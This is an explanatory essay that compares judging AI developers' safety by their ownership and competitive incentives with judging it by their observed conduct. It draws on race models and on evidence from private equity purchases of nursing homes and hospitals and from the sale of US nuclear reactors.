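# Judging AI Developers' Safety by Their Incentives or by Their Conduct

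## Two ways to judge a developer: its incentives and its conduct

A small number of companies, usually called developers, train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. They largely decide for themselves how long to test a model, when to release it and what to do when something goes wrong. Outsiders can judge how safely a developer works from two kinds of evidence. Incentive-based assessment is a judgment of how safe a company is likely to be, based on its ownership, funding, legal form and competition. Practice-based assessment is based on what people can observe of the company's processes, decisions and incidents. Most commentary on AI companies mixes the two, which is a problem only when they support opposite conclusions.

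Two readers assess an imaginary developer. The first has only the shareholder list, the funding agreements and a list of rivals. Venture funds own most of the company, it must raise more money next year, and two competitors sell nearly the same product. This reader expects the company to shorten its testing as soon as testing delays a release. The second has only the test reports and the incident log, and thinks the company is careful because it tested its last four models before release, held one back for a month to repair a fault, and disclosed two incidents within days.

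The two readers could both be right if the company is careful now and the pressure on it is growing. They could also both be wrong, because the accounts don't show whether financial pressure has ever changed a decision about testing, and the test reports may leave out tests the company ran.

### The chain from ownership to outcomes

Both readers rely on the same chain of causes but start at different points in it. Ownership and competition shape incentives, meaning what managers and staff stand to gain or lose. Incentives shape practices, such as the time a company gives to testing. Practices shape outcomes, including accidents.

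| Link | Judging by incentives | Judging by conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership to incentives | The assessor sees part of it, in charters, share structures and funding terms | The assessor ignores it |
| Incentives to practices | The assessor assumes it | The assessor ignores it for the past, and assumes for the future that new pressures will not change the practices |
| Practices to outcomes | The assessor assumes it | The assessor sees part of it, through incidents, and assumes the rest |

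The main attraction of judging by conduct is that it requires fewer assumptions. But the company controls much of what outsiders see, and a record of conduct covers only the past. Ownership is harder to hide and slower to change. Both methods have trouble linking a developer's practices to outcomes, because the AI catastrophes people fear most have not happened, so nobody can count them and check which practices prevented them.

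Economists and legal scholars have given several reasons to expect the middle link, from incentives to practices, to hold. Each reason depends on assumptions that may or may not fit an AI company.

### Legal form and the buyer who cannot check

A company's organisational form is its legal type and its ownership. In an ordinary for-profit corporation, shareholders elect the directors and may take the profits. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and the law forbids it from distributing its surplus to the people who control it. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

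Mixed forms are common. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) describe the enterprise foundation, a nonprofit that owns and controls a for-profit business. The Danish brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk are both controlled by such foundations. Hwang and Lund group the AI developer Anthropic with these companies because it is a public benefit corporation over which a trust with a public purpose holds powers. They also note that actual control varies widely. The foundation that holds a majority stake in the French company Pierre Fabre, for example, says it takes no part in operational management.

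The leading explanation of why form should affect quality is contract failure, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed in 1980. Markets work well when buyers can compare products, bargain, and tell afterwards whether they got what they paid for. Buyers of nursing home care often can't. The resident may be too frail to judge the care or complain about it, and an insurer may be paying. A for-profit owner can then skimp on care and keep the savings. A nonprofit has no owner who can keep them, so a buyer who can't check quality has a reason to trust it more.

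The theory holds only if buyers cannot judge quality and a ban on distributing profits removes the reward for skimping. For legal form to explain buyers' choices, buyers must also notice it. Hwang and Lund doubt that they do, because people pick a hospital for its location, its doctors and the insurance it accepts. They add that foundations control successful makers of car parts, furniture and chocolate, products that any buyer can inspect. Hansmann himself, answering a critic, wrote that contract failure is much weaker for the services that nonprofits typically sell than for those that donors typically fund. AI developers are funded by sales and investment, so even by his account the theory applies to them only weakly.

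*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, raises a harsher objection. A nonprofit's managers are not allowed to take profits, but they can take leisure, so they have their own reason to skimp on quality when poor work takes less effort. Hwang and Lund are more hopeful. They argue that a sincere and specific purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve elsewhere, by giving managers a clear direction, motivating staff and giving people around the organisation a standard to enforce. If nonprofits work this way, an assessor has to find out whether the staff believe in the purpose, and reading the charter is not enough to establish that.

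A further difficulty with AI is that contract failure is about protecting buyers, while many of the harms people fear would fall on those who bought nothing. A customer can see whether a model writes good software, but has little reason to pay extra for assurance that it won't help a stranger build a weapon.

### Effort moves to what is measured

A different theory concerns the people inside an organisation. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, to spend more time on what it covers. Factory workers paid by the piece may likewise produce more goods but of lower quality,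 or neglect the machines.

In the two-task version of the model, the employer can reward the measured task and has no way to measure the other. The best bonus on the measured task has this expression in its numerator:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes when the worker puts more effort into the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes tiring as the worker does more of it. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 10. If the tasks don't interfere with each other, C₁₂ is zero and the expression equals 10. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the expression falls to 5, and the employer should offer a weaker bonus. If the tasks help each other and C₁₂ is minus half of C₂₂, it rises to 15. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. In that case,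 the unmeasured task is essential, both tasks draw on the same pool of attention, and a worker on a fixed wage is willing to do some of each.

An AI developer can easily measure its revenue and track its release dates, but it can't easily measure how well it is preventing a rare disaster. Investors who reward managers for growth, and managers who reward staff for shipping products, should therefore expect attention to drift away from safety, even if nobody wants that.

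The prediction weakens in three situations. First, safety and product quality may be complements, as when the same work makes a model more reliable for customers and less likely to do damage. Second, someone may find a way to monitor the neglected task. Third, the company may give the tasks to different people, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, with the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A separate safety team fits that advice, provided it can delay a release.

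The theory also poses a problem for practice-based assessment. Once outsiders grade a company on a particular figure, improving that figure becomes a measured task, and the company may shift effort to it from hazards that nobody measures.

### Rivals who trade safety for speed

Competition adds pressure from outside the company. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability equal to its safety level s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity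 between teams.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating an equally safe rival, instead of losing to it, is worth s × e. The gain from trimming is therefore ε × se/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases that the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams keep trimming until gain and cost are equal:

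s = μ / (e × n), with a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity is halved, or if μ doubles so that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, both choose complete safety.

Information increases the risk. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 per cent when each team learns its own capability. Each team then sets its safety at half its capability, so the weaker team takes more risk. This matters for judging a single company, because even the race model does not predict that developers with the same incentives will be equally reckless. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead and is low when the lead is narrow.

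Some later work supports the conclusion that more rivals mean more danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. But Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough.

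The model also rests on strong assumptions, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates: safety measures slow a firm down, a disaster hurts every firm equally, and firms choose once, with no chance to respond to each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing reduces safety but denies that it is each side's best move whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases the racer's own risks and makes its opponents more likely to race.

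*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, rather than choosing only once. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing cannot last, because each firm would rather protect its future income. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

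That middle region is a serious problem for anyone who judges by incentives alone. One industry could race while another with the same owners, profits and dangers held back, and an observer could tell them apart only by their conduct. Secrecy also has a different effect here. In the 2013 model, ignorance of capabilities makes the race safer, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its rival can react. The second setting looks closer to the AI industry, where developers release models repeatedly and watch each other closely.

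### Can a careful company stay in the race?

In 2024, some advocates of AI regulation argued for an extreme form of the incentive view, in which founders' motives hardly matter because only companies that behave as profit-maximisers stay at the frontier. Staying there, they said, takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and big investors can pay for it, and these backers need a return. A developer that gave up profit for safety, beyond what the law or its customers required, would lose its backers to a less scrupulous rival, then fall behind and lose its researchers and influence.

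Internal safeguards then become ineffective. Executives can always argue that profit serves safety, since a company without money has no say in how the technology develops. They and large investors can also change the company's structure. If the board resists, staff and computing power can move to another company, leaving the board with little left to govern.

The advocates were equally sceptical about safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. Unless a law or a contract backs it, a framework binds a company only for as long as its leaders want it to. Meta had published none at the time and did not seem to have suffered for it. The advocates concluded that outsiders should focus less on company structures and promises and more on legislation.

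The argument is strong, especially its point that backers can leave, but it holds only if the selection is strict. A developer with loyal investors, a comfortable lead or customers who pay for reliability has some slack, which its managers can use for safety. The argument's advocates also granted that safe products are often the best products. And if every safeguard that survives is counted as one that has not yet cost anything, no conduct could count against the theory.

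The usual reply is that companies under similar pressure behave differently. Outside graders, for instance, give competing developers quite different marks for their safety practices. An experiment with individuals offers some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player race under fixed competitive rules. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but added to their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

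Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether more risk would make people more careful, and found no difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In analyses the researchers had not planned, players were more likely to choose Unsafe when a rival had just done so or when they had fallen behind, and those whose first choice was Unsafe tended to choose it more often later.

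The participants were playing a short game in which a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the results are weak evidence about companies. Players under the same rules behaved differently, and their early habits lasted, which supports the reply. But much of the difference was associated with a player's position in the race, which is itself a kind of incentive. A developer that is six months behind a competitor in the same market, for example, is under different pressure from that competitor.

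To separate real concern for safety from convenient behaviour, an assessor can look for costly signals, which are actions that a company indifferent to safety would be unlikely to take because they sacrifice money or position. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study in international relations, explains that a resolved sender can distinguish itself from an unresolved one by accepting a loss that the unresolved one would probably refuse. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea to AI policy in a 2023 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two of the mechanisms they describe are sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start, and tying hands, or making a public commitment that will be damaging to break.

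A developer that holds back a finished model while its rivals sell theirs has incurred a sunk cost. A published safety framework is at most a tied-hands signal, and a weak one if nobody outside can detect or punish a breach. Legal form may also be a poor signal. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* argues that the nonprofit form costs an untrustworthy and inefficient provider even less than it costs a trustworthy one, whereas a signal should cost the untrustworthy provider more. Cost is also hard to judge from outside, since an assessor learns little from a delay if the model wasn't ready anyway.

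### Separating ownership from everything else

Suppose for-profit nursing homes have more deaths than nonprofit ones. Profit-seeking may be the cause, or the for-profit homes may have had sicker residents from the start. The second possibility is a selection effect, a difference between groups that existed before the ownership or policy in question. The same problem arises with AI companies. Founders who worry about safety may choose unusual legal structures and also run careful companies, in which case companies with those structures would be more careful even if the structures had no effect.

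Researchers often deal with this by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Suppose investors buy some nursing homes but not others. Deaths rise from 10 to 12 per 100 residents in the homes that were sold, and from 10 to 11 in the others. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the sale would appear to cause 2 extra deaths per 100 residents. But deaths also rose by 1 per 100 in the unsold homes, perhaps because of a bad winter, so the estimated effect of the sale is 2 − 1 = 1 extra death per 100 residents.

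The subtraction also removes fixed differences between the groups. If the sold homes had started at 14 and risen to 16, the answer would still be 1. However, it does not remove differences in trend. The investors may have looked for homes in decline, where deaths were going to rise by 2 whoever owned them. In that case the sale did no harm, but the estimate is still 1. The method relies on the assumption that, without the sale, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check this by looking at whether deaths in the two groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the sale.

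Nobody can do this calculation for AI developers, because there are only a handful of them, their legal structures differ, and there is no control group. By contrast, there are thousands of American nursing homes, and many have changed owners.

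## Private equity in US nursing homes: ownership changed and deaths rose

Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and a larger amount of borrowed money, then try to sell them at a profit within a few years. They bought many American nursing homes in the 2000s and 2010s. Gupta, Howell and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of the effect on patients in *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021). They calculated that private equity ownership raised the death rate of short-stay patients by 10 per cent and caused 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. They revised the paper in August 2023, retitling it *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, and the Review of Financial Studies published it in 2024 with an estimated increase in the death rate of 11 per cent.

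### Comparing each home with itself

The revised paper uses federal records on about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals, and the five largest deals included more than half of these homes. Gupta and colleagues measured deaths among 4.2 million short-stay patients, who were usually recovering after time in hospital. The patients were all on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. The study counted deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it. About one patient in six died in that period, so even a small proportional change in the death rate means many more or fewer deaths.

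The buyers favoured larger homes in more urban counties, and homes with lower official quality ratings. Because these homes already differed from others, the researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change within each purchased home with the change at other homes. Outcomes in the two groups had not been diverging before the sales, and the researchers found little or no effect when they repeated the analysis with false, earlier sale dates.

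On this comparison alone, deaths rose by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 per cent. But after a purchase, homes also admitted fewer people with dementia or depression, and fewer who needed a lot of help with daily activities. Such patients cost more to look after, and Medicare's payments don't fully cover the difference. Admitting healthier patients should have lowered the death rate, so it could have hidden a decline in care.

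To deal with this, the researchers used distance. People tend to choose a nursing home near where they live (the median distance was 4.8 miles), and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm should have little to do with how ill they are. For each patient, the researchers took the distance to the closest private equity home and subtracted the distance to the closest home not owned by private equity. Economists call this kind of variable an instrument: it affects which option people choose and, ideally, affects the outcome only through that choice.

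A simplified calculation shows how distance can be used to estimate the effect on deaths. Among the half of patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home, 24 per cent went to one, compared with 4 per cent of the other half. Suppose that 17.4 per cent of the first half died and 17.0 per cent of the second (these two rates are invented). The gap in deaths is 0.4 percentage points, and an extra 20 per cent of patients went to a private equity home because of where they lived. If those patients account for the whole gap, their risk of dying rose by 0.4 / 0.20 = 2 percentage points.

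The actual estimate, which combines the instrument with the before-and-after comparison, was also about 2 percentage points, or 11 per cent of the average death rate. The estimate would be wrong if people living near private equity homes were already sicker, or if something else about those places raised their death rate. Nobody can rule that out entirely, but the two halves were almost identical in age, sex, marital status and the conditions that make patients expensive, and the estimate barely changed when the researchers left out all the data on patients' health.

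The main figures changed somewhat between the first draft and the revision:

| Effect of private equity ownership | February 2021 draft | August 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths during the stay or within 90 days | Up 10% (1.7 points) | Up 11% (about 2 points) |
| Extra deaths over twelve years | 20,150 | 22,500 |
| Years of life lost | 160,000 | 172,400 |
| Amount billed for the stay and the next 90 days | Up 11% | Up 6% |
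| Interest payments by the home | Up over 300% | Up 224% |

The estimated death toll depends heavily on the use of distance as an instrument. At 2 extra deaths per 100 stays, 22,500 deaths implies about 1.1 million stays in private equity homes. At the 0.3 points from the simpler comparison, that many stays would mean about 3,400 deaths. The larger figure is more believable, because the simpler comparison can't adjust for improvements in patients' health that the records miss, but it is less precise. When the researchers estimated the effect on an average patient, and not just on those whose choice of home depended on distance, they got 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.0, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 4.3.

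The harm also varied among patients. Those most inclined to go to a private equity home fared worst there, while those least inclined did slightly better than they would have elsewhere. The instrument accounts for how patients chose homes but not for how investors chose them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to the homes that private equity firms wanted to buy, and that a randomly chosen home might have responded differently to private equity ownership.

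### From the owner to the bedside

Private equity fund managers usually sell a company after three to seven years and typically keep 20 per cent of the gain. Most of the purchase price is debt, which the company has to repay, not the fund. An owner who expects to run a nursing home for decades might settle for a lower and steadier profit, but a fund generally can't, because leaving the business as it was seldom produces the return its investors expect.

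HCR ManorCare, one of the largest chains in the sample, is an extreme example. The Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, bought it in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain began paying rent on them. A Washington Post investigation found that care deteriorated after that sale. By 2018 ManorCare could no longer pay its interest and rent and entered bankruptcy.

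Across all the homes, building rent rose by about 77 per cent after a purchase, and interest payments more than tripled. Management fees, which the homes pay to their new owners, rose by about 6 per cent. The homes' reported net income did not change, so an outsider could have learned very little from it about what the owners were earning.

Meanwhile, spending on nurses fell by 2 to 2.5 per cent. The cut was to front-line staff, the nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses who do most of the lifting, washing and cleaning. Their hours per patient per day dropped by about 3 per cent. Registered nurses, who are more highly trained, worked about 10 per cent more hours, but from such a low base that total nursing hours still fell.

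Gupta and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra registered nurses. Managers may have been protecting care for the sickest patients or responding to regulators, who monitor registered nurse staffing closely and make Medicare payments conditional on it. The second explanation fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that people shift effort towards what is measured. Either way, the pattern of deaths matches the staffing changes. Mortality rose by about 14 per cent among lower-risk patients, who depend more on someone noticing that they need help, and by about 8 per cent among high-risk patients, who need more medical treatment.

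Still, the staffing cuts are too small to explain most of the deaths. The researchers calculate that the lost front-line hours would raise the death rate by about 0.25 percentage points, roughly an eighth of the total effect, based on an earlier Californian estimate of how nursing hours affect mortality. In the 2021 draft they could explain about a third of the effect, but only by including a 50 per cent rise in the use of antipsychotic drugs, which are dangerous for old people. The main analysis in the revised paper leaves out the antipsychotic result. Longer stays may have contributed. Private equity homes kept some low-risk patients longer than other homes would have, and Medicare pays the full cost of the first 20 days.

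Evidence from Illinois, where payment rules changed rather than ownership, gives some support to the staffing explanation. The state began to pay nursing homes more through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, if they kept staffing high. *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* (2026) reports that some aspects of patients' health improved modestly under that policy.

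The evidence for debt as a cause is stronger than the evidence for short deadlines. Ratings and staffing fell further in homes that already had large liabilities when the fund bought them. If deadlines were the main problem, older funds, which have less time left to repay their investors, should have made deeper cuts than young ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This test is weak, however, because all these funds have short horizons compared with other owners.

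The government inspects nursing homes and rates them from one to five stars, so somebody judging the homes by their conduct would have had official data. After a purchase, the inspection part of the rating fell by 0.08 stars, or about 3 per cent. The ratings also leave out deaths, which Atul Gupta, who co-wrote the study, called "a glaring omission" in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. An assessor who relied on the stars would have correctly seen a decline in quality, but only a small one, at homes where the death rate had risen by about a tenth.

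### One kind of for-profit owner against another

The study compares private equity with other for-profit owners. Gupta and colleagues left nonprofit homes out of the revised analysis because those homes may have goals besides profit. Private equity ownership changed how much the people in control stood to gain by raising profits quickly and how much debt the home had to service, but not the home's legal form. The result therefore measures the effect of a stronger profit incentive and doesn't directly show whether a nonprofit would have kept more patients alive. This is a reason to examine an AI developer's funding terms, debts and managers' share of any gain before its legal form.

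The researchers also considered whether chain size, rather than private equity ownership, explained the effect, since a buyer might absorb independent homes into an impersonal chain. They still found the effect when they repeated the analysis using only the five largest deals, in which the chains already had more than 100 homes each and hardly grew afterwards.

Other studies of these purchases mostly agree, with qualifications. In *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes*, Braun, Jung and colleagues (2021) compared permanent residents of 302 homes that private equity firms had bought with those of 9,562 other for-profit homes. They found that emergency visits, avoidable hospital admissions and costs all rose after a purchase. Huang and Bowblis used a similar distance method on five chains in Ohio and found little sign of worse care, but they did not examine deaths.

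Local competition also matters. In *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity homes competed harder than others where they had strong rivals, and exploited their market power more where they didn't. This held even among homes bought in the same deal, with the same owner and presumably the same financial targets. In race models, by contrast, closer competition tends to make everyone less careful. The difference is probably because nursing homes compete for the people bad care would hurt, which is less true of AI developers.

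### Emergency departments and hospital nurses

Hospitals provide a second test of private equity. *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, by Miller, describes a 2025 study in which Kannan, Song and colleagues compared 49 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 293 similar ones that they hadn't. Between 2009 and 2019, deaths among Medicare patients in the emergency departments of the purchased hospitals rose by 7 per 10,000 visits relative to the others, a 13 per cent increase from the starting rate of 52. Spending on emergency department salaries fell by 18 per cent, and the number of full-time employees across the hospital fell by almost 12 per cent.

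This design, again difference-in-differences, separates the effect of ownership from selection fairly well. Song's earlier work found that private equity buyers tend to pick financially healthier hospitals, which doesn't fit the usual defence that they take over hospitals already in trouble. The comparison can't remove the effect of a change in the patients, which probably hid some of the harm here. The purchased hospitals transferred more patients elsewhere, and those patients tended to be sicker. According to HealthDay's *ER deaths increase after hospitals are purchased by private equity firms* (2025), the researchers thought that the remaining patients were probably healthier on average, yet more of them died. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports no change in mortality in intensive care, but the transfers make that result hard to interpret.

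The evidence on for-profit status itself is weaker. In another 2025 study, Muir, Lasater and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania compared nursing in for-profit and nonprofit hospitals in Illinois. Nurses in the for-profit hospitals had more patients each and rated their hospitals worse on safety and infection prevention. Operating margins did not differ significantly between the two groups, which suggests that the for-profit hospitals could have afforded more nurses. But only eight of the 113 hospitals were for-profit, according to Penn Today, the university's news service. The data also came from a single year, and the study does not separate the effects of ownership from those of selection. Muir told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that the study can show associations but not causes.

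A much larger follow-up has the same limitation. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 for-profit with 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten states. In the for-profit hospitals, 71 per cent of nurses said their staffing was not safe, compared with 54 per cent in the nonprofits. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, 30-day death rates in the for-profit hospitals were 0.48 percentage points higher for surgical patients and 1.13 points higher for medical patients. Differences in staffing statistically accounted for 45 per cent of the surgical gap and 40 per cent of the medical gap.

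Those are large gaps, but studies that follow hospitals as they convert to for-profit status have found only limited changes in mortality. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that for-profit and nonprofit hospitals differ in long-standing habits of organisation and staffing, which a change of ownership doesn't alter and a conversion study can't detect. They may be right, but a selection effect would produce the same pattern. If well-staffed hospitals tend to be nonprofit for historical reasons, patients would be safer in them, but converting a for-profit hospital to nonprofit status would do little to make its patients safer.

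### More deaths in nonprofit homes

By contrast, one study found higher death rates in nonprofit and government nursing homes than in for-profit ones for much of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Understanding Nonprofit and Government Ownership* (Melo, 2023), a working paper for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, compared 8,695 for-profit homes with 2,694 nonprofit and 629 government homes. In the summer of 2020, for-profit homes had about one more COVID death per 300 residents than the others, after adjustment for other differences. From that September, however, the nonprofit and government homes had more deaths from other causes and more deaths in total. Between April 2021 and March 2022, they had about 3.5 more total deaths per 100 residents than the for-profit homes.

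Melo attributes this to the residents' isolation. Keeping visitors out protected staff and residents from infection, but it separated only the residents from their families, since the staff went home every evening. Loneliness can speed up the decline of people with dementia, who make up about half of all residents. A manager who is not allowed to keep the profits has less to lose by siding with the staff, even if strict rules discourage families from choosing the home. This argument is similar to the earlier objection to contract failure, except that it concerns the staff's wishes instead of the managers' leisure.

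Two details fit this account. Mobile phone data show that visitor numbers fell by 4 percentage points more at nonprofit and government homes, and the gap in non-COVID deaths was widest where many residents had dementia. But the study can't separate the effect of ownership from other differences between the homes. Melo doesn't follow homes through a change of owner, and the data on deaths begin in May 2020, so they can't show whether nonprofit homes already had higher death rates before the pandemic. Nonprofit homes had more residents with dementia from the start. Melo adjusts for that, and for star ratings, staff shortages and local conditions, but not for residents' age or general frailty. A 4-point difference in visitor numbers also seems small compared with the number of deaths attributed to it.

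The two comparisons of legal form, one in hospitals and one in nursing homes, are weak and have opposite results, so neither should change a judgement much. The private equity findings are better supported.

### Why ownership was informative here

The researchers could compare sold homes with unsold ones in the same region and year because thousands of nursing homes did much the same work under the same federal payment rules, and funds bought them at different times. Deaths are common among these patients, hard to conceal and recorded by the government for everybody, so even an effect of 2 percentage points was detectable. If the outcome had been an accident that happens once a decade across the whole industry, the same staffing cuts could have gone on for years without showing up in the data.

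Patients and their families could not easily notice the decline. Government programmes supply about three-quarters of a home's revenue at fixed rates that do not depend on quality, and earlier research found that families respond weakly, if at all, to the star ratings. Admissions to the purchased homes rose by about 3 per cent. This is an example of contract failure, which does not affect every business that private equity buys. Gupta and colleagues cite research finding that private equity ownership improved product quality in restaurants, where a customer who gets a bad meal can go elsewhere next time.

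Finally, the savings came from cutting care. Nursing staff account for about half of a home's operating costs, so an owner who needs cash for interest and rent will soon consider cutting nurses' hours. A purchase need not hurt anyone when the new owners have other ways to make money. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* found that emergency visits fell slightly after private equity firms bought primary care practices, with no significant change in preventable hospital admissions. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke*, a study of German hospitals that changed hands, found that deaths after heart attacks fell by almost 10 per cent over three years. The acquired hospitals had become more likely to run a cardiac catheterisation laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked arteries, and they also had more nurses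 for the first two years.

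## The sale of US nuclear reactors: the feared decline in safety did not appear

Until the late 1990s, American utilities ran the country's nuclear reactors and sold the electricity at prices that state regulators set to cover the utilities' costs. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) describes how utilities sold almost half of the 103 reactors to independent power producers, which own power stations and sell electricity at market prices. The median sale was in 2001.

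Some policymakers expected the new owners to neglect safety for profit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, warned in its *Fact Sheet on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation* that competition could leave some utilities unable to pay for safe operation in the long run. Others predicted that the buyers would manage the reactors better than the utilities had.

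### What changed at the plants that were sold

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested these predictions with difference-in-differences, comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those the utilities kept, and adjusting for size and technology. Meltdowns are too rare for this comparison, so Hausman used less serious indicators: fires, workers' exposure to radiation, the NRC's responses to serious violations, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that point to a malfunction.

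Hausman reports that all four fell at the sold plants relative to the others. The estimates are noisy because the events are infrequent, but they held up in several versions of the analysis. In an earlier draft, Hausman (2011) concluded more cautiously that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and in some cases improved.

The sold plants also produced about 10 per cent more electricity, according to Davis and Wolfram, mainly because their outages became shorter. A reactor that runs for more of the year has more chances to malfunction while running, so even an unchanged number of incidents would have been a good result.

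Selection is less of a worry here than it was with nursing homes, where investors chose which homes to buy. Reactors were sold largely because their states had deregulated. Safety may still have been on a different trend in those states than in others.

### Why a profit-seeking owner might do more maintenance

A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner wants it running all the time. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011), a summary of Davis and Wolfram's work, puts the profit from each extra hour of operation at about $120,000 for a typical plant. A fault that closes the plant for 30 days (720 hours) therefore costs an owner selling power in a competitive market about $86 million in lost profit, plus repairs.

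Hausman modelled how owners decide on maintenance to find when deregulation should improve safety. A simplified example with partly invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose a repair costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a 30-day shutdown in the coming year from 10 to 5 per cent. On average, it saves 5 per cent of the $86 million such a shutdown would cost, or $4.3 million, so an owner who sells at market prices gains by making the repair.

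Under price regulation, customers paid part of both bills. If *a* is the share of the repair cost that falls on the owner and *b* is the owner's share of the shutdown loss, the repair is worth doing when:

b × $4.3 million > a × $2 million

After a sale, *a* and *b* are both 1. Suppose that before the sale the utility bore half of the repair cost but only a tenth of the shutdown loss. The repair would have cost it $1 million and saved it $0.43 million, so it had no financial reason to do the work. Selling the plant would then make the repair more likely. But if the utility could have charged customers for 95 per cent of the repair, its cost would have been only $0.1 million, and it would have made the repair without a sale.

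Hausman suggests that cost-based pricing had weakened the utilities' incentive to avoid shutdowns. On this account, the new owners had much more to lose from a shutdown, so they improved management and maintenance, which led to more electricity and fewer incidents.

### When the same reasoning predicts less safety

The argument holds only for faults that cost the owner money. A hypothetical backup system costs $1 million a year, prevents no ordinary faults, and lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would do $300 billion of damage, the system is worth $3 million a year to society. If the owner would lose only $3 billion, it is worth $30,000 a year to the owner, who would not install it. A price-regulated utility might well install it, because state regulators generally let utilities charge customers for safety improvements.

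American law widens this gap. According to Heyes, an economist, the Price-Anderson Act has largely removed operators' liability for accident damage outside the plant. Hausman accepts that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and concludes that nuclear plants will always need strict safety rules.

Competition also makes work that requires a shutdown more expensive. At $120,000 an hour, an extra week of inspection costs about $20 million in lost profit. The shorter outages that Davis and Wolfram found could therefore reflect better planning or less thorough work. The incident counts are some evidence for better planning, but a skipped inspection might take years to cause a fault.

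The owner of a plant near the end of its life has a further reason to put off repairs. A $20 million repair that saves $4.3 million a year by preventing shutdowns, for example, takes just under five years to pay for itself, so an owner who expects to close the plant in three will not make it. For this reason, Hausman warns that the findings may not apply to plants facing closure.

### The dispute over the data

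Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the figures on initiating events. After correcting what they considered errors of method and data, they found that the effect of the sales was much smaller and less statistically significant. It was not significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, a two-page reply in the same journal volume.

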